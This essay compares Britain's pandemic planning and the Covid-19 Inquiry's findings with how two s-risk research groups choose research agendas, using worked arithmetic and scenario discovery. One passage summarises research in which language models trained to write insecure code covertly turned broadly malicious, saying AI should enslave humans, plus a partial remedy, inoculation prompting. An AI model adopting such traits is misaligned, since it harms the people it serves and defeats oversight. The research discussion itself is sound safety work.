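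The Department of Health based the scenario for emerging diseases on SARS alone. Its expert committee had called an outbreak of that size likely, but had declined to estimate the likelihood or impact of a larger one. If deaths from epidemics are as heavy-tailed as the historical record suggests, one or two small outbreaks are weak evidence of how large the next will be. Covid-19 has killed about 22 million people worldwide, roughly 27,000 times the average death toll of SARS and MERS (own arithmetic).

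Even influenza pandemics vary too much for one scenario to cover. The 1918 pandemic killed 228,000 people in the United Kingdom, while the official toll there in the 2009 pandemic was 457. In 2010 Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 pandemic, warned that people might mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction.

### What the plan left out

Britain's only national pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was written for flu. Its planners assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5 percent of those people would die if no treatment worked. In a population of 67 million, that is 837,500 deaths. Officials thought they could adapt the strategy to other respiratory diseases, which they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". The government abandoned almost all of the strategy when Covid-19 arrived.

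The death toll assumed in the influenza scenario was high enough, since it was about what an uncontrolled Covid-19 epidemic would have caused, or higher. The United Kingdom's official count of Covid-19 deaths was 225,668 in June 2023, but lockdowns and vaccines had kept it down. Hallett puts the death rate at 0.67 to 1.18 percent of infections. At that rate, about 400,000 to 710,000 people would have died if 90 percent of the population had been infected (own arithmetic), and perhaps more once hospitals were full.

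The strategy failed because it included too few measures. Planners assumed that a new virus would spread whatever they did, so they aimed to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks. They relied on medicines, vaccines and non-binding advice about hygiene and staying at home. They had no adequate plans for testing, contact tracing, quarantine or border screening on a national scale. They had not worked out when a legally enforced lockdown might be justified, and the Treasury had not planned for one.

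The scenario for emerging diseases did assume contact tracing, but only for an outbreak small enough for basic tracing to control. Neither plan fit Covid-19, which called for the measures used against SARS on the scale of an influenza pandemic. Hallett argues that if officials had considered the two plans together, they could have had a tracing system ready to expand. Tracing would still have been harder than it was for SARS, because many people with Covid-19 have no symptoms.

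Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, told the Inquiry that the failure to plan for prevention was a much bigger error than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. He had been responsible for the strategy for eighteen months, so he had a motive to blame the thinking he inherited. But his argument is plausible. A second plan for a coronavirus pandemic would have achieved little if it had also treated the deaths as inevitable, while an influenza plan that included mass testing and tracing would have been useful against Covid-19. Planning for more scenarios helps mainly when it leads planners to prepare different measures.

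Katharine Hammond ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which produced the risk assessments. She said her staff lacked the capacity to plan for multiple pandemic scenarios. Five routes of transmission, three levels of severity, and spread with or without symptoms already make 30 possible scenarios (own arithmetic). Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, agreed that nobody can keep a specific response ready for every possibility, and recommended general capabilities instead. A few scenarios that call for different measures might be enough to show which capabilities are missing.

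Hallett recommended that the government stop relying on single worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios, covering different risks and different severities of each. She also asked for a new strategy that would consider prevention, set out possible responses with their costs, and be fundamentally reassessed at least every three years.

She agreed with the Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the risk assessment in 2021, that likelihood should count for less in setting priorities. The academy's reason was that likelihood is often hard to estimate with confidence. That is a good reason to avoid strict cut-offs and to favour measures that would help in many scenarios of unknown probability. Taken literally, though, giving likelihood less weight would be a mistake, because expected harm depends on probability as much as on severity.

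### British planning since the Inquiry

By 2022 the government had added more general scenarios for pandemics and emerging diseases to its risk assessment. In its reply to Hallett, the UK Government (2025) broadly agreed with her recommendations and said that it now updated the assessment several times a year. It kept the system in which one department leads on each risk, but gave the Cabinet Office a larger role. Hallett had wanted to abolish that system for emergencies that affect the whole of society. Markson (2025) noted in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* that ministers also did not adopt her proposal for an independent statutory body on preparedness.

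In March 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) replaced the 2011 strategy with its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which lists five main routes of transmission: respiratory, oral, blood or sexual, touch, and through living carriers such as mosquitoes. In *UK government approach to implementing the strategy (England only)*, DHSC promises response plans for all five, tested in advance. The strategy comes with about £1 billion of investment in health protection, according to the UK Government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*.

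It makes sense to organize response plans by route of transmission because the same measures can often slow diseases that spread the same way. Better ventilation can reduce the spread of both influenza and coronaviruses, although they belong to different virus families. Mosquito control doesn't help against either because mosquitoes don't transmit them.

The official worst case has changed much less. In the 2025 National Risk Register, which DHSC cites, it is still a respiratory pandemic without countermeasures, in which half the population falls ill and 840,000 people die. The 2011 assumptions give exactly the same number of deaths for a population of 67.2 million (own arithmetic). The UK Health Security Agency has committed to start developing variations of the worst case for every route of transmission (UKHSA, 2026).

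British planners still prioritise one class of disease. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *First health security risk assessment highlights risk of respiratory pandemic and AMR* (2026) reports that UKHSA ranked respiratory infections with pandemic potential, such as influenza and new coronaviruses, as the greatest risk to health security. This class is limited to one route of transmission but covers many diseases, including ones that do not exist yet. There is little evidence so far on how well the new plans would work. DHSC expects to publish the full findings of Exercise Pegasus, a national pandemic exercise, in winter 2026.

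### From a list of diseases to families of viruses

WHO began its list of priority diseases after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, to direct research towards dangerous diseases that lacked vaccines and treatments. The 2018 version had eight entries: Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, Ebola and Marburg, Lassa fever, MERS and SARS, Nipah and related viruses, Rift Valley fever, Zika, and "Disease X", which stood for a pathogen not yet known to cause disease in humans. Health Policy Watch's *WHO consults scientists over pathogens with pandemic potential* describes how WHO later consulted scientists on a replacement for the list.

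Covid-19 shows how hard it is to judge the accuracy of such a list. Hallett calls it a Disease X because nobody knew of the virus before it appeared. But the virus is closely related to the one that causes SARS, which had its own entry on the list. Someone could say either that the list missed the next pandemic or that it included the right kind of virus.

Including Disease X reminded people that the list was incomplete, but it gave laboratories little to study. A family of viruses is more useful, because researchers can study its known members and hope that the results apply to undescribed ones. Hallett cites an estimate that mammals and birds carry about 750,000 undescribed viruses that could spread to humans and cause epidemics.

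WHO's *Pathogens prioritization* (2024) assessed whole families of pathogens. More than 200 scientists from over 50 countries reviewed the evidence on 28 virus families and one core group of bacteria, which together include 1,652 pathogens. According to the agenda for a May 2024 meeting, WHO set up an expert group for each family. Each group first asked whether any pathogen in the family could cause a "public health emergency of international concern", WHO's term for a serious outbreak that threatens several countries. It then proposed prototype pathogens, which could represent their relatives in research. A central committee reviewed the proposals across all families.

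According to CEPI (2024), a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, the experts judged risk by how a pathogen spreads, how severe a disease it causes, and what tests and other countermeasures exist. Because of the last criterion, a dangerous pathogen can become a lower priority once good countermeasures are available. The result is closer to a ranking by the value of further research than a ranking by expected harm.

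WHO acknowledges gaps in the evidence on transmission, virulence and infections that pass from animals to humans. It treats consistent results across expert groups as a sign that the method is valid. But all the groups followed the same standard procedure and faced similar gaps, so they could agree while making the same errors. In *Scoping review on the prioritisation of high-consequence infectious pathogens*, Pulik, Sadler and colleagues also note that it can be hard to assess what preparation a hypothetical threat requires.

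A prototype project studies one virus in depth. Researchers might work out the structure of its surface proteins, find the antibodies that block infection, and test a vaccine in animals and people. If a related virus causes an outbreak, they can adapt the design instead of starting again. How much work this saves depends on how well the findings transfer. Suppose each of the 1,652 pathogens had an expected harm proportional to 1/i, where i is its rank. Without any transfer, it would take 30 projects to address half the harm. If the harms of the 29 groups followed the same pattern and every finding transferred within its group, four projects would be enough (own arithmetic). Real transfer lies between these extremes and surely differs from family to family.

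The best prototype virus to study may not be the most dangerous member of its family. Suppose a family has a 20 percent chance of causing the next pandemic. Virus A accounts for 5 percentage points of that, but research on it is only 30 percent as useful against its relatives as against A itself. Virus B accounts for 1 percentage point, but research on it is 60 percent as useful against its relatives. If studying the virus that goes on to cause the pandemic is worth 100, the expected value is 9.5 for studying A and 12.4 for studying B (own arithmetic).

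CIDRAP's *Global leaders stress importance of broad-based, cooperative research* reports that WHO and CEPI called for research on pathogen families as well as on individual microbes. This approach still depends on choosing the right families and representatives. In Scientific American's *These Pathogens Could Spark the Next Pandemic, Scientists Warn*, the virologist Forrester-Soto finds the new list reasonable but says some of the pathogens on it may never cause an epidemic.

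### What the Covid-19 vaccines owed to earlier research

Covid-19 vaccines arrived quickly partly because researchers had already studied other coronaviruses in detail. Coronaviruses enter cells using their spike protein, which changes shape in the process. A vaccine works better if it trains the immune system to recognise the earlier shape, but spike protein made in a laboratory easily changes into the later one.

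In 2017, American researchers working on MERS reported that they could hold the virus's spike protein in the shape it has before fusing with a cell by replacing two of its amino acids with proline, which is unusually rigid. Similar changes worked in other coronaviruses. When Chinese scientists released the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, vaccine designers could make the same two changes at the matching points in its spike. Moderna, Pfizer and BioNTech, Novavax, and Johnson & Johnson all used these changes in their vaccines. Moderna's vaccine entered its first human trial about nine weeks after the genome was released.

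This is good evidence for detailed study. Discovering which two amino acids to replace took close work on particular proteins, and a general programme to improve public health would not have done it. But it is poor evidence for studying only a single scenario. Anyone who had studied MERS because they expected it to cause the next pandemic would have been wrong. The work was useful because the finding also applied to a virus that nobody had yet seen.

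Malik Peiris, a virologist who took part in WHO's assessment of coronaviruses, told Scientific American that no human vaccine was available for any coronavirus before the pandemic. He expects vaccines for one member of a virus family to help scientists prepare for the others, and notes that many antiviral drugs work across a group of viruses. The earlier projects were therefore useful against a different target even though they had not produced an available vaccine for their own.

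Some of what the vaccine designers used came from work outside the coronavirus family. Researchers had earlier locked a surface protein of respiratory syncytial virus into its pre-fusion shape, which encouraged them to try the same with coronaviruses. Companies had also developed mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions for making a viral protein, with many diseases in mind. The stabilised spike helped but was not essential, since the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine used a spike without the two proline changes and still protected people. Nobody can say exactly how many months the stabilised spike saved. Enormous public spending and trials run in parallel with manufacturing also sped up development.

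Scientists studied MERS mainly because it was already killing people, not because they had carefully chosen it as a sample of its virus family. Its success as a prototype shows that findings can transfer within a family, but not that a committee can pick the best representative in advance. The project is also easy to remember because the next pandemic happened to be caused by a coronavirus. Research on Lassa fever, Nipah and Rift Valley fever has not yet had a comparable test, and any assessment of the whole list should include the cost of that research.

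The same caution applies to Britain's focus on influenza, because one pandemic is too little evidence to judge how often a plan would succeed. If a severe influenza pandemic had begun in 2020, Britain would have seemed to have prepared for the right disease, even though its plan would still have lacked adequate measures to stop the disease spreading. The stronger criticisms, such as Hine's in 2010, could have been made before the pandemic and do not depend on which virus came next.

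SARS and MERS also show that when harm is heavy-tailed, a close study of one case may reveal a mechanism that many others share, but little about how bad the others could be. Vaccine researchers used MERS to learn about the structure of the spike, which was similar enough across coronaviruses for the same change to work in several of them. British planners used SARS to judge how many people a coronavirus might kill, but the number of deaths differed across coronaviruses by a factor of tens of thousands.

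Before the pandemic, vaccine researchers tested whether findings from one coronavirus applied to another. S-risk researchers cannot run such a test for most of their scenarios. They can study existing cruelty, conflict and neglect, but they cannot observe whether the same mechanisms operate in a future civilisation. Hallett's table lists eleven epidemics since 1889, with estimated cases and deaths for each, and even that record led British planners to underestimate coronaviruses.

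## What the confusion does to research agendas

British officials based their scenario for emerging diseases on SARS, and the choice shaped their preparations for years. A research agenda can last just as long, because once a group has decided which risks matter, it hires specialists, trains students and applies for grants to study them. If the group has mistaken a small share of the risks for a small number of them, the mistake can still affect its work after people have stopped making the original argument.

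### Three percent or three scenarios

In his essay for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding illustrates a narrow strategy with work on the worst 3 percent of sources, and he calls even that "a rather broad class". Suppose there are 1,000 risks, and the expected harm from the i-th worst is proportional to 1/i. The worst 3 percent are then 30 risks, which account for 53 percent of the expected harm. Someone who takes "the worst 3 percent" to mean three specific scenarios will study far fewer risks. Even if they pick the worst three, which account for 24 percent of the harm, they will miss the other 27, which account for 29 percent (own arithmetic).

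A small team may be right to study only three risks. But concluding that nobody needs to study the other 27 is a mistake, and one that does more damage as the field grows.

Early choices are also hard to reverse. Imagine a researcher with ten working years left who already knows one risk well. New evidence suggests that each year of work on another risk would do 40 percent more good, but she would need three years to learn the subject. Her seven remaining years would then do as much good as 9.8 years of her current work, so she does slightly better by staying. Every specialist could correctly reason this way, and the field would keep studying the risk it chose first even after everyone agreed that work on another would do more good. Newcomers have to learn some subject anyway, so they should choose the risk that is more valuable to study. But they need supervisors, who mostly teach what they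 know, and funders, who often want to see a record of published work.

Studying three scenarios closely also teaches researchers little about risks not on the list. The studied scenarios become more detailed and easier to recall, and the experiments on fault trees and forecasts suggest that this makes them seem more likely.

A group can avoid getting stuck with an old ranking of research topics if it treats the ranking as provisional. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open Research Questions* ranked topics by priority and gave 10 out of 10 to comparing the suffering from controlled and uncontrolled AI. The Center now labels both that list and its August 2020 overview of priority areas out of date.

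### Many risks of unequal size

That many risks matter also doesn't mean they all matter equally. In the same list of 1,000, the 600 smallest risks account for 12 percent of the expected harm, but a field that divided its time equally among all the risks would spend 60 percent of its time on them (own arithmetic). Vinding would largely leave these risks out, and his case for a broad approach doesn't depend on including them.

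The Center for Reducing Suffering's *About us* warns against belief digitization, which it calls "most salient hypothesis bias", and says that countless hypotheses deserve some weight. But that weight can be very small. If the i-th risk has weight 1/i, the 1,000th has a thousandth of the weight of the first.

An unranked list of research topics can encourage people to treat the topics as equally important, since each contributor picks whatever seems interesting. The Center for Reducing Suffering addresses this in its list of open questions by making it an ongoing task to assess which questions are most fruitful and which can wait.

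A risk that nobody has examined may not be a minor one. But spending a week on each of 600 neglected risks would take one person about 12 years, so even for a first look, researchers have to select some of the risks or examine several similar ones at once.

### Arguments about the word "narrow"

People can agree on all the facts about an agenda and still disagree about whether it is narrow, if critics count mechanisms and defenders count possible futures. In the invented example with 13 mechanisms, threats between powerful agents were one mechanism, or 8 percent of the list, and accounted for 12 percent of the expected harm. Suppose they could also occur in 300 of 1,000 possible futures. A project on these threats would then seem narrow by the first count and broad by the second.

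If neither the critic nor the defender notices the difference, they will give each other irrelevant evidence. The critic will list more mechanisms that the project leaves out, and the defender will describe more futures in which threats could occur. The defender might also point out that harm is heavy-tailed, which supports focusing on a small share of the risks but doesn't show that threats belong in that share.

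The same confusion can make a plan look broader than it is. A group that spends its whole budget on recruitment does only one thing, but it may call itself broad because its recruits could work on anything. To compare such a plan with the project on threats, the two sides would have to estimate how much harm the plan and the project would each prevent.

### The Center on Long-Term Risk: bargaining and malevolence

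The Center on Long-Term Risk seems an obvious target for Vinding's criticism because it has long concentrated on conflict between advanced AI systems. According to the Center's *Research*, its 2020 agenda on cooperation and conflict still influences its priorities, but two newer agendas cover most of its current work, one on bargaining between AI systems and the other on malicious traits in them.

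The bargaining agenda, which the Center published in April 2026, concerns safe Pareto improvements, changes to how agents bargain that leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a contested resource. If neither can see the other's commitment in time, both may make the demand and be unable to back down.

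Suppose the resource is worth 100 and a war would destroy 70 of it, leaving each side with 15. The two systems could agree beforehand that, if bargaining fails, they will simulate the war and accept the simulated outcome. If the simulated war ends evenly, each side gets 50. Another method is to give the successor a surrogate goal, a new goal such as protecting a worthless object, that it cares about slightly more than its original one. An opponent making threats would then threaten the object, and nobody would suffer if the opponent carried out the threat.

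DiGiovanni gives two reasons why these methods are unusually robust. The agents don't have to agree on what a fair division would be, and each can demand as much as it would have without the method. The second reason matters because raising demands could make conflict more likely, and lowering them could leave an agent open to exploitation.

He expects advanced AI systems to use such methods by default, but not with overwhelming probability. Early systems, or the people who supervise them, might make hasty commitments that rule the methods out. For example, developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all humans, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could avoid this by letting the system adopt surrogate goals when it cannot consult anyone.

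DiGiovanni argues for the agenda on the grounds that the stakes are large, the measure is robust, and a small effort now might keep the measure available. This argument is about the marginal value of the work. DiGiovanni doesn't infer from a heavy tail that only a few scenarios matter, but the argument does depend on how much suffering would come from conflict. If Baumann is right that agents are very unlikely to carry out threats on a large scale, the agenda may address only a small part of the expected suffering.

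The reasons for the other agenda are even closer to Vinding's. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda*, Niels Warncke writes that "no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely", so the group looks for insights that would be useful in many different scenarios. It studies personas, which are bundles of traits that tend to occur together in language models. The group's earlier experimental work focused on suffering caused by conflict. It now also studies sadism, spite and an excessive desire to punish, which could lead a powerful system to cause suffering without any conflict.

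### Why concrete mechanisms help

The persona work shows how useful it can be to test a claim about a specific mechanism. In a study listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of the models then behaved badly on unrelated questions, for instance by claiming that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. So whether the code led to bad behaviour depended on the context in which the models learned to write it.

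The Center's researchers and their collaborators then developed a remedy called inoculation prompting. They instruct the model to show an unwanted trait during training, then remove the instruction. The trait then appears much less often, possibly because the instruction makes the training examples less surprising, so the model changes less in general. Later experiments showed that prompts similar to the original instruction could still bring the trait back, and that the remedy also weakened some desirable traits. Researchers found the problem, a partial solution and the solution's flaws within about two years.

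A numerical example shows how much testing can help. Suppose a group has ten possible measures, each with a 20 percent chance of removing 5 percent of the harm it targets and an 80 percent chance of doing nothing. If the group picks one without testing, it removes 1 percent of the harm on average. If it can test all ten reliably and use one that works, if any does, the average rises to 4.5 percent. Without tests, an agenda would have to target about four and a half times as much harm to remove the same amount. If there is only an even chance that the tests are informative about future systems, the average with testing falls to 2.7 percent (own arithmetic).

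The main doubt about both agendas is whether their results will apply to future systems. DiGiovanni says that it is unclear how well evidence from today's models will transfer, and that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts. Making a chatbot give malicious answers is also easier than showing that the same process could produce a powerful system that wants to cause suffering.

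The Center on Long-Term Risk's choice of agenda also depended on more than the size of the risks. Its *2025 Plans* named three candidates for its main experimental work: personas, interactions between several AI systems, and AI assistants for strategic research. The group said it would choose by tractability, its team's skills and opportunities to collaborate. It wanted to become a leader in one area, partly to build relationships with AI companies. These are sensible reasons for a small organisation to specialise, but they do not show that the chosen topic accounts for more expected suffering than the others. *A Case for Model Persona Research* (Warncke, Riché and Tan, 2025) likewise describes personas as especially tractable.

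The Center on Long-Term Risk has since narrowed its focus further, deciding to concentrate on malevolent personas (*Summer Update 2026*, 2026). Of its eight summer fellows, six worked on personas, one on bargaining and one on broader strategy for s-risks. The bargaining agenda had very limited capacity, so the Center started a four-week course to find more people for it.

It also keeps some room for other ideas through a new programme that supports affiliates who work independently, including on agendas outside its main areas. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes separate research on when the Center's interventions might backfire and what conditions would make them safe to use. A focused team can easily neglect this question because its members have strong reasons to believe in their project.

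### The Center for Reducing Suffering: values and capacity

The Center for Reducing Suffering, which Baumann and Vinding founded, covers a wider range of subjects. Its strategic plan has three research areas: ethical views that prioritize reducing suffering, how s-risks could arise, and how to choose practical priorities. The group also wants to build a lasting community of people who can reduce suffering. Its interest in s-risks extends to the conditions that Baumann calls risk factors.

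The Center gives uncertainty as its main reason for this breadth. It takes no position on whether, when or in what form powerful AI systems will emerge, and it wants to avoid an overly narrow focus on scenarios such as a rapid takeover by a single system. This is a reason not to study only a few specific scenarios, but it is compatible with giving some risks much more attention than others.

The case for building capacity is strongest if later researchers will know much more. Suppose researchers today have a 10 percent chance of choosing a measure that works, and researchers in 20 years will have a 50 percent chance. A year of work saved until then would be worth five times as much. Waiting is worthwhile if there is more than a 20 percent chance that the later researchers will exist, share today's goals and still have time to act (own arithmetic). The Center for Reducing Suffering compares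 its strategy to patient philanthropy, in which donors invest money to spend later.

Another argument for the Center's approach is that specific measures need support. A proposal to protect artificial minds will probably fail if voters and officials don't care whether those minds suffer. Greater concern for suffering could make many such proposals possible, including responses to risks that nobody has described yet.

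But it is hard to tell whether this work succeeds. The Center lists the lack of reliable feedback as an obstacle to long-term work. It can count readers and course participants, but these counts don't measure whether an s-risk has become less likely. Its chart of how its activities should reduce suffering, updated in December 2025, does include the assumptions behind each step and the group's confidence in it, so critics can at least identify which step they doubt.

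The Center for Reducing Suffering's plans for 2026, described in *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025), were general. They included an introductory fellowship, new research on s-risks and ethics, a book by Vinding, community events and video content. The center has a staff of about three, so each new activity leaves less time for the others.

By late 2026 the Center for Reducing Suffering had become more specific. In posts published alongside its *Essay contest* on space expansion, it names AI and space as two areas it expects to be especially important in its near-term work. It hopes to raise $100,000 by March 2027 to hire one or two researchers to develop policies in these areas, and it plans to start a working group on s-risks and AI governance in January 2027.

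This is consistent with its warning about narrowness, because AI and space are broad areas that contain many scenarios. But the two organisations' agendas are now more similar. The group that studied conflict now also studies malevolence without conflict, and the group that stressed open-ended research has chosen two areas for closer work.

In practice, they still disagree about how soon people can learn something useful from AI systems. If today's models resemble the systems that could cause s-risks, experiments on personas may be more useful than another decade of general capacity building. If the dangerous systems arrive much later and work differently, people may learn little from the experiments, and a larger community with better values would be more useful.

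### Studying a region instead of a list

Researchers who want to study the worst few percent of futures can look for conditions those futures share, instead of examining hundreds of them or picking three. Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert described a method for this, called scenario discovery, in *Thinking inside the box* (2010). They applied it to a proposed renewable energy requirement in the United States to find which combinations of conditions would make the policy expensive.

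The method has four steps:

1. Build a model with several uncertain inputs and run it for many combinations of their values.
2. Choose a threshold and mark the cases that are bad enough to be of interest.
3. Use an algorithm to find "boxes", which are ranges of a few inputs that contain many of the bad cases and few of the others.
4. Compare the possible boxes, choose the most useful and check that its conditions are not an accident of the sample.

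Three measures help with the choice. Coverage is the share of all bad cases that fall inside the box. Density is the share of cases inside the box that are bad. Interpretability is how easily people can understand and use the result, so it is higher with fewer boxes and fewer conditions per box.

Suppose a model of the future has four inputs with ten possible values each. Two are scales from 1 to 10, one for hostility between great powers and one for the weakness of law enforcement. The others are the place where a conflict begins and the kind of being it harms most. All 10,000 combinations are equally likely. The amount of suffering doubles with each step up either scale and does not depend on the place or the kind of victim.

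The worst 300 of these futures, or 3 percent, account for just over half of the expected suffering. In 100 of them both scales are at 10, and in the other 200 one is at 10 and the other at 9. Any three individual futures account for at most 0.75 percent of the expected suffering (own derivation). A researcher who wrote detailed scenarios about three of them would also have to decide where the conflict begins and who the victims are, although neither affects the total.

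The algorithm starts with all 10,000 futures, 3 percent of which are bad. It repeatedly removes the slice that most increases the share of bad cases among the rest. Here it removes the low values of hostility and weak enforcement one at a time. After 16 removals, only the futures with both scales at 9 or 10 are left.

| Conditions that define the box | Futures in the box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
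| None | 10,000 | 100% | 3% |
| Hostility at least 9 | 2,000 | 100% | 15% |
| Hostility and weakness both at least 9 | 400 | 100% | 75% |
| Hostility 10, weakness at least 9 | 200 | 67% | 100% |

The third row is probably the most useful because it includes every bad future and a policymaker can remember its two conditions. Adding a second box to the fourth row would cover the remaining bad futures and give perfect coverage and density, but the result would be harder to explain. The third row also includes 100 milder futures, but these are the next worst in the model, or tied for next worst, so a policy that prevents them still has value.

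Coverage counts all bad cases equally, even if some are much worse than others. The box in the fourth row contains 67 percent of the bad futures but 75 percent of their suffering (own arithmetic). If the goal is to reduce expected harm, analysts should weight each case by its probability and severity. They should also not treat density as a probability, because modellers often choose cases to cover the range of possibilities without claiming that they are equally likely.

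The method's most serious limitation is that it searches only the futures the model can generate. Suppose the model leaves out peaceful economies that exploit enormous numbers of digital minds, and that these include another 300 equally bad futures. The true coverage of the third box would then be 50 percent, but the table would not show this. Similarly, a model in which every new coronavirus was as easy to contain as SARS could not have generated the Covid-19 pandemic.

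Nobody has a credible simulation of the distant future, so for now scenario discovery is more useful for parts of the problem than for the whole. Researchers could run thousands of negotiations between language models, varying the stakes, time pressure and available information. They could then mark the cases where a model makes a reckless commitment and look for the conditions that best predict those commitments. DiGiovanni proposes something similar without the algorithm. His team plans to collect many ways AI systems could lose the option of safe Pareto improvements, then reduce them to a short checklist of risk factors.

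### What an agenda should state

A research agenda should first state what it counts, such as scenarios, sources of harm or mechanisms, and explain where it draws the lines between them. Researchers could then describe a project on malevolent AI systems as covering one mechanism that operates in many scenarios, so nobody would need to argue about whether the project is narrow.

The second statement is the size of the space, including a rough guess about what is missing. The third is the share of expected harm that the chosen risks account for. For example, a group might study the worst three of 13 known mechanisms. If the i-th worst mechanism has a weight of 1/i, these three account for 58 percent of the harm from the whole list. If the known mechanisms account for 10 to 50 percent of all expected harm, the three account for 6 to 29 percent of it (own arithmetic). This range is wide, but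 it is much more informative than a claim to study the worst risks.

Someone who shares DiGiovanni's doubts about precise probabilities may object that such numbers would be made up. The group could then give a wider range, or say that it cannot estimate the share and chose its topic for other reasons. Either answer would stop readers from assuming that a focused agenda must cover most of the harm.

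The fourth statement is how many risks the group will study and how far it expects the findings to transfer. The last is what would change its focus. The table compares what the two organisations have said.

| Statement | Center on Long-Term Risk | Center for Reducing Suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Traits of AI systems and failures of bargaining | Broad areas, such as AI, space and ethical values |
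| Size of the space | No number; no single path stands out | No number; countless hypotheses deserve some weight |
| Share of expected harm covered | No figure in its plans for 2025 and 2026 | No figure in its strategic plan |
| Number studied | Two main agendas | Three primary areas |
| What would change the focus | For bargaining, disappointing results from tests on current models | New evidence in general, as part of open-ended research |

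The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the more specific answer in the last row. DiGiovanni says that if tests of current models teach the team less than expected, it will put more effort into theory and into preparing AI assistants for research. But that would move effort within the bargaining agenda. Readers would also want to know what evidence would lead the group to leave the subject. The Center for Reducing Suffering could set a similar condition for its fellowship, such as ending it if few participants are doing relevant work five years later.
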